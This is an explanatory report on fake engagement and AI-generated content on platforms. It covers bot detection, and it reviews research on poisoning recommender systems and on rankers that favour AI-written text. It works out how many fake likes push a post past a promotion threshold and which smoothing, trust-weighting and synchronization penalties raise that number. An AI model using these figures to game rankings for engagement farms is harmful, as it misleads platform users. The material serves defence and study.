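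**Behaviour over an account's life.** An account might post family photographds for five years, go inactive, and then begin liking cryptocurrency posts every four minutes. A simple filter based on account age would pass it, but the sudden change would suggest that somebody had sold or stolen it. Elmas cites research proposing account history as evidence that is harder to fake than the text of a post. A convincing history takes time to build or money to buy. But real users also change their habits, and new accounts have little history to examine.

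### Why the wording of comments is weaker evidence now

Older comment bots often drew on a short list of phrases, so a search for identical sentences could expose hundreds of accounts at once. Comments written by a language model, like reworded captions, escape such searches, and they can also refer to the picture and reply to the previous commenter. Many, such as "Happy birthday, grandma", are too short for an AI detector to judge.

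Recognizing AI text would not be enough to identify fake engagement, because someone who writes English poorly may ask a chatbot to polish a sincere reply, and someone paid to engage can type an insincere one by hand. Wording still helps when careless operators leave part of a prompt in a comment. Otherwise, an account's posting rate, such as 400 thoughtful replies in an hour, is more useful evidence than the text of any single reply.

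### Why a good test still accuses real people

As with detectors of AI text, false flags matter most when what the test looks for is rare. Suppose 2% of accounts are fake, and a test catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of real accounts. Among 10,000 accounts, 200 are fake and 9,800 are real. The test flags 180 fake accounts and 98 real ones, so the share of wrong flags is:

98 ÷ (180 + 98) ≈ 35%

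The test correctly identifies 99% of real people, yet more than a third of the accounts it flags belong to real people. If 10% of accounts were fake, only about 9% of flags would be wrong. A flag that is unreliable across the whole platform can therefore be reliable among accounts that liked a suspicious post, if fakes are more common there.

A second test can help. If it has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent of the first test's, it will flag 162 of the 180 fake accounts and about one of the 98 real ones. Fewer than 1% of the accounts flagged by both tests will be real, but the process will miss 38 fake accounts in total. The mistakes may not be independent, however. For example, students in one hall of residence could fail tests of both connection and timing if they all like a post about their college within a minute of its appearance.

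### Do people respond to bots?

An automated comment or like has more effect if it changes what people do next. *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (Oda, Makovi and colleagues, 2026) tested one form of this on Reddit between April 2025 and January 2026. The researchers selected 2,442 fairly inexperienced users who had recently posted in one of 12 general-interest communities, and randomly assigned each to one of nine groups.

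One group of users received nothing, while users in the other eight groups received a private message and an award worth a dollar, which appeared as a badge on their post. The award came either from an account that looked human or from one that announced "I'm a bot, beep boop". The message praised the user's logic, empathy or moral integrity, or explained that the post had won a lottery. The researchers compared each person's activity in the 12 hours after the award with their activity in the week before.

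None of the eight kinds of award led people to post more often or write more words. Users who won the bot's lottery wrote less than those who received nothing, with p-values of 0.027 for the number of contributions and 0.009 for their length. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the award had no effect. The researchers had planned to correct for the number of comparisons but reported uncorrected values. Correcting for only the eight comparisons with the untreated group would require the smallest p-value to be below 0.00625. Neither result meets that threshold, so the evidence that winning the lottery made people write less is weak.

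People were significantly more likely to send a private reply, usually a friendly one, to the account that looked human than to the one that looked like a bot. The same kind of program ran both accounts, so people who replied to the human-looking one were answering a disguised bot. This matters for reply loops, which depend on people answering.

The experiment gives some reason to doubt that simple automated rewards make people more active, but it doesn't show that bots have no influence. With about 270 people in each group, it could have missed a small effect, and an earlier, larger Reddit experiment with anonymous awards found a positive effect. Oda and colleagues also didn't test public comments or continuing conversations. They considered adding comments written by GPT-4 but found them generic and repetitive, though newer models might well do better.

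Reddit's defences were only partly effective. Six months into the experiment, Reddit had hidden the activity of two of the "human" accounts from other users, while the others remained active.

### Is most online interaction already automated?

Bots' share of web traffic is a poor measure of their share of engagement. Internet security companies commonly estimate that programs make around half of all requests to websites, and supporters of the "dead internet theory" can cite this as evidence that bots now produce most of what happens online. But those programs include search engines indexing pages, shops checking competitors' prices and AI assistants looking things up for their users. Most of them never like a post or write a comment.

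Almost all requests to Botometer were automated, even though most of its users were apparently human. After Elmas removed heavy and machine-like use from the logs, only 0.5% of the 251 million requests remained, and these came from 63% of the requesters.

A low share of fake accounts doesn't show that most engagement is human. If 2% of accounts are fake and each is 20 times as active as a real one, they produce about 29% of all actions. The share of engagement that is fake is a better measure, and Deezer's figure of 8% of streams is one of the few published. Deezer must miss some fraud, but for most of its streams to be fake, it would have to miss more than five in six fake ones. That seems unlikely for a company that has looked so hard for them. Streaming pays per play, which gives people an unusually strong reason to fake it. If most streams are real even so, the claim that most interaction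 everywhere is automated looks implausible. Most of the comments under a particular farmed post could still be automated.

Elmas analysed which accounts people suspect of being bots, using 1.18 million checks of Twitter accounts made with the bot-detection tool Botometer between September 2020 and June 2023. The typical account checked was nearly four years old, compared with two years for Twitter accounts generally, and had about four times as many followers. People disproportionately checked accounts that posted about politics, cryptocurrency or promotions. They seldom checked music fans, who also post often and repetitively. One explanation is that people suspect accounts whose message they dislike, but Botometer was in English, so its users may have seen few K-pop fans.

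Suspicion was more informative when several people shared it. By August 2026, X had suspended 22.3% of the accounts that at least five people had checked on the same day, compared with an estimated 12.9% of checked accounts overall. X suspends accounts for many reasons, so this doesn't show that 22.3% were bots. Crowds also check people who are merely in the news. The most checked account in the log was Elon Musk's, which 217 people checked on one day in August 2022, during his legal dispute with Twitter over how many of its users were bots.

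With music, people seem to suspect AI too rarely. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that 74% of streaming users surveyed in eight countries thought their playlists contained no fully AI-generated music. Among more than 53,000 people who moved to Deezer from other services in October 2026, nearly 57% had at least one such track in their libraries. However, the survey and the library records cover different people, and one track among thousands is easy to overlook.

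## Estimating what fake engagement does to a ranking model

How much fake engagement distorts recommendations depends mostly on when the fake actions arrive and how the ranking model uses them, so a platform can't infer the distortion from the share of engagement that is fake. Ten bot likes on an unknown account's new video may determine whether anyone else sees it, while ten thousand on a celebrity's post may change nothing.

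### The path of a fake like

When a fake account watches and likes a new video, the video gains one view and one like, which can raise its ranking score almost at once.

The next change comes when the model retrains. Many recommenders represent each user and item as a list of numbers learned from the log. To predict a user's interest in an item, they multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products. In this invented example, the first number in each list stands for gardening and the second for chess.

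| | Gardening | Chess |
|---|---|---|
| Fake account | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| New video before the like | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| New video after the like | 0.49 | 0.54 |

The fake account has a history of liking gardening videos, so training on its latest like moves the new video's numbers towards gardening. A common rule for one training step is:

new item numbers = old item numbers + step size × (1 − predicted interest) × account's numbers

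With a step size of 0.5, predicted interest rises from 0.18 to 0.50 for a real gardener whose numbers are 0.8 and 0.2. For a real chess player with 0.1 and 0.9, it rises only from 0.46 to 0.54. A single like moves the numbers far less in a real system, but in the same direction. The fake like therefore changes whom the model shows the video to, as well as recording that somebody liked it.

The recommender then shows the video to real gardeners, and some of them like it. Their likes are sincere and enter the next training set as such.

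### Why deleting the accounts comes too late

If the platform deletes the fake account a month later, it can subtract the like from the video's count and leave it out of the next training run. It can't undo the views real people have already given the video, and the gardeners' likes rightly stay in the log. But the gardeners saw this video because of the fake like, and the log has no reactions from them to the video they would otherwise have seen. To repair the log fully, the platform would need to know what it would have shown each person without the fakes and how they would have responded.

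Seeing the video may also have changed viewers' interests. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa et al., 2019) models a user whose interest in an item grows after each click and shrinks each time the user ignores it. Correcting the recommender in such a model does not reset the user's interest. The paper's analysis is theoretical and its simulations use synthetic data, so it doesn't establish how much real tastes shift.

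Deleting fake engagement can come too late, as it did in Turkey when groups of accounts pushed keywords onto Twitter's list of trends. *Ephemeral Astroturfing Attacks* (2019) reports that accounts under one controller posted a burst of tweets containing a keyword, then deleted them at about the same time. Once the keyword was trending, other users posted their own tweets containing it, and those stayed online. A follow-up, *Analyzing Activity and Suspension Patterns of Twitter Bots Attacking Turkish Twitter Trends* (2023), reports deletions even before the keyword reached the list. Because the attackers were already removing the fake tweets themselves, a platform that only deleted them would have changed little.

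Feedback loops can then extend an early lead. Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020), in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, simulated 20 rounds of recommendation, reaction and retraining with ratings from 6,040 film viewers. Under all three recommenders they tried, the average popularity of the recommended films rose over the rounds. Their explanation is arithmetical. If the log holds D reactions, users add K more, and the recommended items are more popular than the log's average by θ, the new average rises by:

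θ × K ÷ (D + K)

For example, if D is 900,000, K is 100,000 and recommended films average 500 more ratings than the films in the log, one round raises the log's average by 50 ratings. The next round starts from that higher average. The simulation contained no fake accounts, but a film made popular by fake accounts would enter the same loop.

### How many fake likes it takes

Real viewers can still stop the spread of an item with an undeserved lead. Suppose a platform shows a new post to a few people and widens its audience if at least 5% of them like it. Only 2% of real viewers like the post, but every fake account views and likes it.

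After 200 real views, the post has four real likes. Seven fake accounts bring it to 11 likes from 207 views, or 5.3%, which is enough to pass the threshold. If the farm waits until the post has 10,000 real views and 200 real likes, it needs 316 fake accounts, about 45 times as many.

A platform can protect new posts by *smoothing*, which means adding imaginary views at a typical like rate (a *prior*) before it calculates the post's own rate. With a prior of 1,000 views at 2%, the post starts with 20 imaginary likes, and seven fakes no longer make much difference. The platform can also use *trust-weighting*, under which actions by suspect accounts count for less. If the prior has the same like rate as the post, the number of fake accounts needed is:

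(real views + prior views) × (threshold − real rate) ÷ ((1 − threshold) × weight of a fake account)

| Protection | Fakes needed after 200 views | After 10,000 views |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 316 |
| Prior of 1,000 views at 2% | 38 | 348 |
| The same prior, with suspect accounts counting for a tenth | 379 | 3,474 |

Smoothing multiplies the early figure by more than five but adds only about 10% to the later one, because by then the post's own record outweighs the prior. Trust-weighting multiplies both by about ten, but only if the platform suspects every fake account. If it misses one in ten, the figure of 379 falls to 200, because the 20 accounts it missed contribute more than the other 180 combined.

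Farms that publish in bulk don't need every post to reach the 5% threshold. Without fake likes or smoothing, about 7 in 1,000 such posts would reach it by luck after 200 views. Three fake likes per post would raise that to about 49 in 1,000. The prior would keep nearly all of these posts below the threshold, since a post would need 40 real likes from its first 200 viewers.

Smoothing also delays good posts. One with a real like rate of 8% would normally pass the threshold after 200 views, but under the prior it would need 1,000. A platform could shorten the wait by using a different prior for each kind of post, or by giving new posts a guaranteed number of views before judging them. Some designs instead raise new items' estimates. In one of the recommenders that Jiang and colleagues simulated, every new item starts with the equivalent of one click and one non-click, which is a prior of two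 views at 50%. With that prior, the average estimate for the example post would reach 5% with six fakes instead of seven.

Checking for fake engagement is therefore most valuable during a post's first few hundred views, before the platform decides whether to widen its audience. Checking later takes less work overall because fewer posts get that far, but by then fake engagement may already have helped the post reach a wider audience.

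Suppose the boosted post goes to 1,000 more people and 20 of them like it. Its like rate falls to 2.6%, and a platform that checks again will stop promoting it, but the farm has already gained 1,000 views from seven fake likes. Deleting the fake likes at this point returns the rate to 2%, which corrects the post's ranking if the recommender uses like rate. But the post now has 24 real likes instead of four, so a recommender that ranks by total likes will still favour it.

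*Learning Product Rankings Robust to Fake Users* (2020) studies a similar problem in online shopping. Fake clicks harm the shop later, by corrupting its estimates of which products people want. They do no harm in the round when they occur, because the shop's objective counts only clicks by real customers. The paper proposes a ranking algorithm for a shop that can't tell which customers are fake.

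### From fake profiles to data poisoning

Researchers were studying such attacks long before generative AI. Recommenders that compare users' ratings were an obvious target, since anyone could open several accounts and rate films or books. *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems* (2009) cites a 2004 conference paper by Lam and Riedl, "Shilling recommender systems for fun and profit". A *shill* is someone who pretends to be a satisfied customer.

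Researchers now usually describe planting fake profiles in training data as *data poisoning*. The profiles have become more elaborate. *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* (2025) adds written reviews to them, because newer recommenders use reviews as well as ratings. But attacks that work in a laboratory may not work on a real platform. *Spattack* (2025) points out that several attacks assume the attacker can see all or much of the platform's record of who interacted with what, which outsiders rarely can.

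Small groups can sometimes have a large effect without fake accounts. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems* (2024) simulated fans adding a new song to their own playlists, using a million Spotify playlists and a model that recommends the next song. According to the abstract reprinted in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), groups controlling under 0.01% of the training data, or fewer than 100 playlists in a dataset of a million, got the song up to 40 times as many recommendations as songs that appeared equally often. Songs that appear so rarely normally get very few recommendations, so 40 times as many may still be few. Even so, the result suggests that volume is a poor measure of an attack's effect, because the gain came mostly from where the fans placed the song.

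Most of this research measures whether an attack moves an item up the ranking of a model trained once. The result can change when the model is retrained repeatedly. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), a study of how recommenders affect the variety of what people consume, found that an apparent increase in individual variety gave way to a steady decline as retraining continued. Tests over several rounds of retraining are uncommon. Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025), in *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, screened 347 papers and found only 24 that tested a remedy for bias through repeated retraining or on live users.

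### What CoSimRec measured

*CoSimRec* (Li, Shao and Lyu, 2026) simulated the whole loop and measured what reached users outside the attack. Each main run had 200 simulated users, of whom 170 were ordinary, 10 were opinion leaders and 20 were coordinated accounts. The users chose among 1,000 items, including 40 targets that the coordinated accounts promoted.

Each run lasted 30 steps. At each step the coordinated accounts interacted with the targets, and the recommender updated its record. It then gave each of the other 180 users a list of ten items. Those users clicked, liked, commented or shared according to a probability model, and their responses fed into the next step. Users' histories came from three public datasets, covering news (MIND), films (MovieLens) and music (LastFM).

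Their main measure is the targets' exposure share, counted only in the lists shown to those 180 users. They call it the *algorithmic penetration rate*, or APR:

exposure APR = target items shown to non-coordinated users ÷ all items shown to them

Some targets would appear in the lists without any attack, so the researchers repeated each run with the same users, items and random seed but no coordinated activity. They subtracted that result from the result with the attack to get the *APR-Lift*. They measured engagement with the targets separately, because people may ignore recommendations.

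The table gives the average lift over ten runs for "master-worker" attacks, in which the accounts act together on shared targets within short periods. Popularity ranking orders items by accumulated activity. The feedback ranker combines activity with other signals, including freshness, quality and how well an item matches the user's interests.

| Dataset | Random order | Popularity ranking | Feedback ranker |
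|---|---|---|---|
| MIND (news) | 0.0 points | 2.5 points | 3.1 points |
| MovieLens (films) | 0.0 points | 13.3 points | 9.8 points |
| LastFM (music) | −0.1 points | 45.1 points | 31.3 points |

Over a run, the 180 users see 54,000 recommendations. A lift of 45 points gives the targets about 24,000 more of them, or four to five extra places in each list of ten. The targets were just as available when the order was random, but the attack gained nothing, so the fakes increased the targets' exposure only when the ranking used the activity they produced.

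The lift on LastFM was 18 times the lift on MIND under the same popularity ranking. Li and colleagues hypothesize that people return to the same musicians, which lets activity build up, while news goes out of date quickly. They did not test this explanation.

Results also varied between similar recommenders. Two models that represent users and items as lists of numbers were almost immune on news and films, but on music one had a lift of 26 points and the other 1.5. A platform can't assume its recommender is safe just because a similar one did well on another kind of content.

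Fake profiles that interacted only with the target film had no effect on LightGCN, a graph-based recommender that learns from chains of shared interactions, because nothing connected them to real users. The researchers then gave each profile 20 popular films in common with ordinary viewers. At 5% fake profiles, one obscure film rose by more than 1,250 places but never entered a top-20 list. The success rate was 5.5% at 10% fake profiles and 97% at 20%. Accuracy for real users at 20% was the same as with no attack (a recall of 0.0701), so a platform that monitored only accuracy would not have noticed the attack.

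The 97% comes from attacks on a single obscure film, so it may not hold for other films. The attacks also needed fake profiles equal to a fifth of the user base, which would be 200,000 on a platform with a million users. The researchers measured success here by whether the film reached top-20 lists rather than by APR-Lift, so the result can't be compared directly with those for popularity ranking.

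### Which ranking changes helped

Li and colleagues also tested changes to the ranking score during master-worker attacks. Each figure below is the average change in the targets' exposure across the three datasets and two vulnerable rankings.

| Change to the ranking | Effect on target exposure |
|---|---|
| All penalties combined | −85% |
| Penalty for low credibility | −78% |
| Penalty for synchronized activity | −71% |
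| Less weight on popularity | −30% |
| Penalty for similar content | +13% |
| More varied lists | +26% |

The first two figures are upper limits. The credibility penalty used the simulation's labels of which items were targets, and no real platform has those labels. The synchronization penalty is more realistic because a platform can observe when accounts act, but the simulation gave it error-free information. On a real platform, likes from real people can also arrive close together.

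Varied lists made the problem worse on average, even though variety is a popular remedy for feedback loops. Spreading recommendations over different kinds of item removes some of the targets' competitors without lowering the targets' own scores. A farm that covers many subjects might even benefit from the added variety.

The results were worse than average under popularity ranking on LastFM, where the attack did the most damage and the best of the six changes cut target exposure by only 27%. If a ranking depends almost entirely on accumulated activity, replacing the ranking method may work better than adding a penalty.

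Each change could reduce clicks if it pushed down items that users wanted. The researchers define this loss as the fall in click rate compared with an undefended ranking. For the synchronization penalty, they report small average changes but give no figures. The clicks come from simulated users, so they are weak evidence of how the penalty would affect clicks on a real service.

All the results depend on a probability model of how ordinary users respond, which the researchers did not calibrate against real behaviour. In a check on the news data, they had a language model respond on behalf of the opinion leaders and found a lift of 0.2 points, indistinguishable from zero. That check lasted only three steps, so it is unclear whether the different responses or the shorter loop removed the effect.

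The size of the attack relative to the user base also matters. One user in ten was a coordinated account, a heavy attack by most platforms' standards. When the researchers raised the number of users to 1,000 and kept the attack the same size, the lift on LastFM fell.

Master-worker attacks gained more exposure than attacks by bots acting more independently, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing because the master-worker accounts also concentrated on shared targets. The paper describes the interaction budget as fixed, but a policy need not use all of it, and any difference in the number of actions would affect the result. Exposure gained per fake action, which the paper also defines, is the fairer measure for choosing between defences against volume and defences against synchronization.

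### Evidence from live platforms

Experiments on real sites have mostly tested one step in the path, how a visible count affects the next person who sees it. In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) randomly altered the ratings of comments on a news-sharing site. A fake positive rating made later positive ratings 32% more likely and raised final ratings by 25% on average. Fake negative ratings had no lasting effect because users corrected them. According to MIT News, the experiment ran for five months and covered 101,281 comments, and the researchers could not name the site for legal reasons.

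An effect of that size would raise the real like rate of the post in the threshold example by 32%, from 2% to 2.6%, which is still far below the 5% threshold. But a post with a real rate of 4% would reach 5.3% and could keep its wider audience after the platform deleted the fake likes. Fake likes may therefore do the most lasting damage among posts that were already close to the threshold.

Two field experiments on software found no such herding. Shen and Sood (2026), in *Social Proof is in the Pudding*, started with 622 new Python packages on GitHub, where users "star" projects they like. They arranged extra stars for 100 of the packages, including 50 bought stars each for 25 of them. The median package in this group of 25 gained 69 more stars than the untreated packages, and the median in the more lightly boosted group gained 19 more. Neither group had detectably more downloads than the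 untreated packages over the following months. In the second experiment, they used a script to download each of 4,814 packages 100 times, and real downloads did not speed up afterwards.

Shen and Sood kept the doses small for ethical reasons, since neither the packages' owners nor the people choosing software had agreed to take part. They deliberately added too few stars to put a project on GitHub's trending page, so the experiments tested whether people trust a number, not what happens when an algorithm acts on it. Downloads also vary so much that the second experiment could reliably detect a change in the average only if it exceeded about 83%. Developers who pick bad software also suffer for it later, unlike people who like a bad picture. The news-sharing experiment found no herding on posts about information technology either.

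Observational data from GitHub suggest that fake engagement has a modest, short-lived effect. In *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*, He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2024) identified 18,617 projects with suspected fake-star campaigns and estimated how each month's stars related to the real stars that followed.

| 1% more stars in one month | Change in real stars the next month | The month after | Later months |
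|---|---|---|---|
| Real stars | +0.36% | +0.15% | +0.10% |
| Fake stars | +0.07% | +0.03% | −0.04% |

Fake stars initially had about a fifth of the effect of real ones, and their effect later turned negative. These estimates come from a regression, which can't prove that the stars caused the changes. A developer who buys stars may also neglect the software, for example, and lose real stars for that reason. Of the 1,783 projects still online, 78 had appeared on GitHub's algorithmic trending page, but whether fake stars put them there is unknown. Hao He and colleagues recommend that GitHub use trust-weighting, giving more weight to stars from active users or from developers who use the software.

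### Why outsiders can rarely measure the effect

GitHub publishes who starred what and when, and He and colleagues say they could not have done their study without that openness. To measure the effect on a social feed, a researcher would need to know which actions were fake, what the ranking model did with them, and which posts each user then saw. Platforms keep most of this data private. *Estimating the Impact of Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on Content Recommendations* (Mehta, State and colleagues, 2022) concludes that outsiders generally can't estimate the true harm without it. Platforms do publish data on the networks they remove, but often weeks or months after the attack.

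Mehta and colleagues instead ran simulations using the histories of 2,500 active Reddit users. In preliminary results, attacks of similar size had very different effects under different sorting options. Misleading posts gained far more views under "Controversial", which favours posts with many votes both for and against, and almost none under "Rising", which favours recent posts with many comments and upvotes. The choice of ranking formula also mattered a great deal in CoSimRec.

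Even with complete records, it would be hard to tell what fake engagement caused. In *Studying the societal impact of recommender systems using simulation*, Narayanan argues that a platform evolves as one unit over a long period, so there is no unaffected copy to compare it with. A study of a single moment leaves out the feedback loop through which a fake like has its later effects.

A platform could estimate the effect more accurately with an experiment. It could take posts that have received suspected fake likes, ignore those likes when ranking a random half, and compare how many real people see each half. This comparison could overstate the effect because the posts compete for the same places. If ignoring the likes moved 100 views from one half to the other, the gap between them would be 200. Comparing separate countries or language communities would reduce this competition but leave fewer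 groups to compare.

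## Judging what real clicks on synthetic content teach a recommender

A platform that removed every fake like would still have to interpret the real ones. A real like accurately records what someone did, but a recommender trained on it can still show that person more of something they don't want.

### Why people react to posts they don't want more of

Suppose four people stop at a generated video of a wood-carver at work.

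| What the viewer was doing | What the platform records | What could reveal the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Admiring a craftsman she took to be real | A like | Telling her it is AI-made, then asking if she wants more |
| Staring at the hands in disbelief | Forty seconds of watch time | Asking whether he wants more videos like it |
| Warning others that it is fake | A comment | Reading the comment |
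| Enjoying it and thirty similar clips, then regretting the lost hour | Thirty-one completed views | Asking her the next day |

A comment warning that a video is AI-generated may do the most to spread it. At X's August 2026 weights, each percentage point of predicted probability that a viewer will reply adds 0.05 to the ranking score, while each point for a "not interested" tap subtracts 0.43. People who hate AI slop therefore help it spread when they complain in the comments, unless the platform treats those complaints differently from other replies.

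Giving more weight to thoughtful comments could make this worse. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, report on a workshop with staff from seven platforms, where participants said that high-effort reactions, such as long comments, tend to be more valuable for keeping users than low-effort ones. That may be true in general, but the longest comment under a farmed video might be a careful explanation of why the carver doesn't exist, and it would get more weight than a comment saying "Amen".

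There is some evidence that people reply to things they oppose. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), the full paper behind the survey of 715 X users, also reports reactions tracked over 24 hours. Posts that Democrats liked or reposted tended to express values they held (correlations of 0.25 and 0.41), but posts they replied to did not (−0.07). Republicans showed a similar drop, from 0.22 and 0.28 to 0.06. The figures for replies are shaky because replies made up only 6.8% of 961 recorded reactions, or about 65. They also concern political and personal values, and people might reply differently to synthetic posts like the one of a fake wood-carver.

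Ranking by engagement rewarded engagement farms well before generative AI. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2019 Facebook analysis of popular American pages and groups for African Americans, Christians and Native Americans. Administrators outside the United States, mainly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran a substantial share of them. Their main tactic was to repost material that had already drawn a lot of engagement.

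### The case for trusting the clicks

Many people enjoy synthetic content. Liking generated kittens is no more a mistake for a platform to correct than liking cartoons. An engineer who discounts a user's likes because he finds the kittens tacky is replacing her taste with his own.

The commercial evidence supports the same conclusion. People use a feed more when the platform ranks it by predicted engagement than when it shows recent posts first. In a 2020 experiment that Cunningham and colleagues cite, a mostly chronological feed cut time spent by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. Users whom Twitter kept on a chronological feed for years saw about 38% fewer posts a day. These experiments compared whole ranking systems, including their quality rules, so they can't show that AI slop brings people back.

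The argument is strongest for viewers who know that AI made what they are watching. It is much weaker for the woman who admired the carver, because she approved of a skill that nobody had used. A platform could find out how much this matters by taking a random sample of people who liked such videos, telling them the videos were made by AI, and asking whether they want more. If nearly all say yes, the original likes were good evidence of what they want, but if most say no, the recommender should learn much less from likes that people gave without knowing.

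### Where engagement and stated value come apart

The two best experiments on this question compared engagement with what people said they valued, though neither ran that test. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, studied 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each person, the researchers used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets from the engagement-ranked feed, and also gathered the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

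Readers rated the ranked tweets higher than the recent ones overall, but only by 0.06 standard deviations. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random ranked tweet would be rated higher than a random recent one about 52 times in 100. Among political tweets, the ranked ones were rated 0.18 standard deviations lower, and on the same assumption would be rated higher only about 45 times in 100. The algorithm also favoured angry tweets. Readers rated the ranked tweets 0.47 standard deviations angrier than the recent ones.

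Milli and colleagues also reordered each person's tweets by what that person said they wanted to see. The new order contained less anger, partisanship and hostility, but the last two fell mainly because tweets from the other political side dropped out. Ranking by what people say they want can therefore narrow a feed. However, the researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of them selected by the engagement algorithm. A platform with thousands of candidates might find civil posts from the other side.

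The overall result is probably more relevant to engagement farming than the political one, because birthday pictures and rescued cats provoke little anger. The small positive result across all tweets suggests that engagement was a somewhat better guide to non-political tweets. The experiment supports a special rule for farmed political posts more than it supports ignoring likes on generated pictures of kittens.

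Møller, Romero and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media*, tested AI-assisted writing rather than ranking. They put 680 Americans into groups of five for three ten-minute discussions about cats and dogs, the health benefits of oats, and universal basic income. Some groups had no AI help, while each of the others had one tool running on GPT-4o.

| Tool | Effect on activity | Effect on perceived quality |
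|---|---|---|
| Chat assistant | Longer comments (29 words on average, against 19 without AI) | Comments less informative, replies rated lower |
| Conversation starters | Longer comments, more likely to get a reply | Comments less informative, replies rated lower |
| Feedback on drafts | Longer comments | Replies rated lower |
| Suggested replies | Longer comments, more "love" reactions | Replies perhaps rated slightly higher |

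All four tools also increased dislikes. The conversation starters show the risk for a recommender most clearly, because they produced more replies but participants thought less of the discussions. A model that counted replies as a sign of quality would have promoted those discussions.

The experiment differed greatly from engagement farming. Participants took part in good faith, and most didn't paste in the AI's text. In the chat groups, only 13% to 16% of comments directly overlapped with what the assistant wrote. Participants also had to stay for the whole discussion, while users of a real platform could scroll past. The result shows that AI help can raise activity and lower perceived quality at the same time, but it doesn't show how often this happens in a feed.

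### Source bias

Some ranking models place AI-written text above human text of similar meaning before anyone has seen either, a tendency called *source bias*. People click more on whatever is near the top, so their real clicks then seem to confirm that they prefer the AI version.

Zhou, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Escalation of Source Bias in User, Data, and Recommender System*, simulated this loop with Amazon listings for health, beauty and sports products. They asked language models to rewrite each product description without changing its meaning, then tested four recommenders that predict which product a shopper will review next. In a check on 50 examples per category, human raters showed no consistent preference for either version.

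The researchers measured how near the top of the list the right product appeared under each description, and compared the two scores:

relative difference = (human score − AI score) ÷ average of the two scores

For example, one recommender scored 41.2 with the human descriptions of health products and 48.7 with ChatGPT's versions, a difference of −17%, where a negative number means that the AI text ranked higher. The simulation had three stages, which the researchers present as the past, present and future of recommendation.

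| Stage | Where AI text appears | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly human content | Only among the products to be ranked | ChatGPT's versions ranked higher in 21 of 24 tests |
| A mixture | Also in shoppers' histories | The more AI text in the history, the larger its advantage |
| Mostly AI content | Also in the training data | The advantage grew with retraining, then levelled off |

Without correction, the difference on health products reached −109% to −122%, so the human descriptions scored only about a quarter to a third as high as the AI ones. After 20 rounds, all four recommenders had also become less accurate in all three categories, losing 3 to 16 points on a 100-point scale.

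The way the researchers simulated shoppers made this result more likely. They set the chance that a shopper looks at position k in the list to k^(−η). If η is 1, half of shoppers look at the second item and a third at the third. In the main simulation η was infinite, so nobody looked past the first item, and every click went to the item the model already ranked first. Real shoppers scroll, which gives the human version some chance of being clicked. Three other click models, which learned from data, also produced a growing bias, so the pattern doesn't depend entirely on that extreme setting.

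Zhou and colleagues propose a correction applied during training. A language model rewrites every item, whoever wrote it, and the recommender pays a penalty whenever it scores the two versions differently:

training loss = ranking loss + α × (difference between item versions) + β × (difference between history versions)

α and β set the strength of the penalties, and a further term in the history penalty is meant to keep different shoppers' histories distinct. The platform doesn't have to know which items AI wrote, which helps because detectors often make mistakes. On health products with text from several language models, the correction brought the difference to between −8% and +13%. Accuracy improved in 8 of 12 comparisons and fell slightly in the other four. Penalties that are too strong reduce accuracy.

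This correction would remove an advantage that comes from AI wording. It wouldn't lower the rank of a birthday picture that does well because thousands of people send good wishes. Source bias also doesn't necessarily favour farms over everyone else, since an honest shopkeeper can run a product description through the same chatbot.

### The dispute over the cause

Most research on the cause comes from search, where a model scores how well a passage answers a query. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Perplexity-Trap*, attribute the bias to *perplexity*, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict:

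perplexity = exp(−average log probability of each word)

If the model gives every word a one-in-ten chance, the perplexity is 10. Language models tend to choose likely words, so their text usually has lower perplexity than human writing.

The researchers had a language model rewrite the same documents at different temperature settings, which control how often it picks unlikely words. Lower temperatures produced more predictable text, and a search model gave that text higher relevance scores. In a second test, they estimated how much of a document's perplexity (how unpredictable its text is to a language model) came from AI authorship, then measured whether that part affected its relevance score. Ten of the 18 estimates were statistically significant, and all ten linked lower perplexity to higher scores.

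That second test assumes that AI rewriting changes a document's score only by changing its perplexity. If rewriting also makes the text more specific or better organized, the estimated effect of perplexity includes the effect of those improvements.

Two papers from 2026 attribute this bias to the training data instead. Developers commonly train search models on MS MARCO, a large collection of queries paired with relevant passages. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (Xion and Nejdl, 2026) tested search models before and after this training. Beforehand, the model Contriever favoured human text by 20% on one dataset and 18% on another, using the same measure as Zhou and colleagues. Afterwards, it favoured AI text by 26% and 23%. Perplexity measured with the search models themselves predicted relevance little better than chance.

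Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for this reversal in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*. The relevant passages in MS MARCO tend to be more fluent and use slightly more specific words than the rest, and AI text differs from human text in the same two ways. A search model can therefore learn to use these features as a shortcut for judging relevance. Five models trained on relevance labels each favoured AI text on all 14 datasets, although some differences were too small to be significant. Other kinds of search model had mixed preferences.

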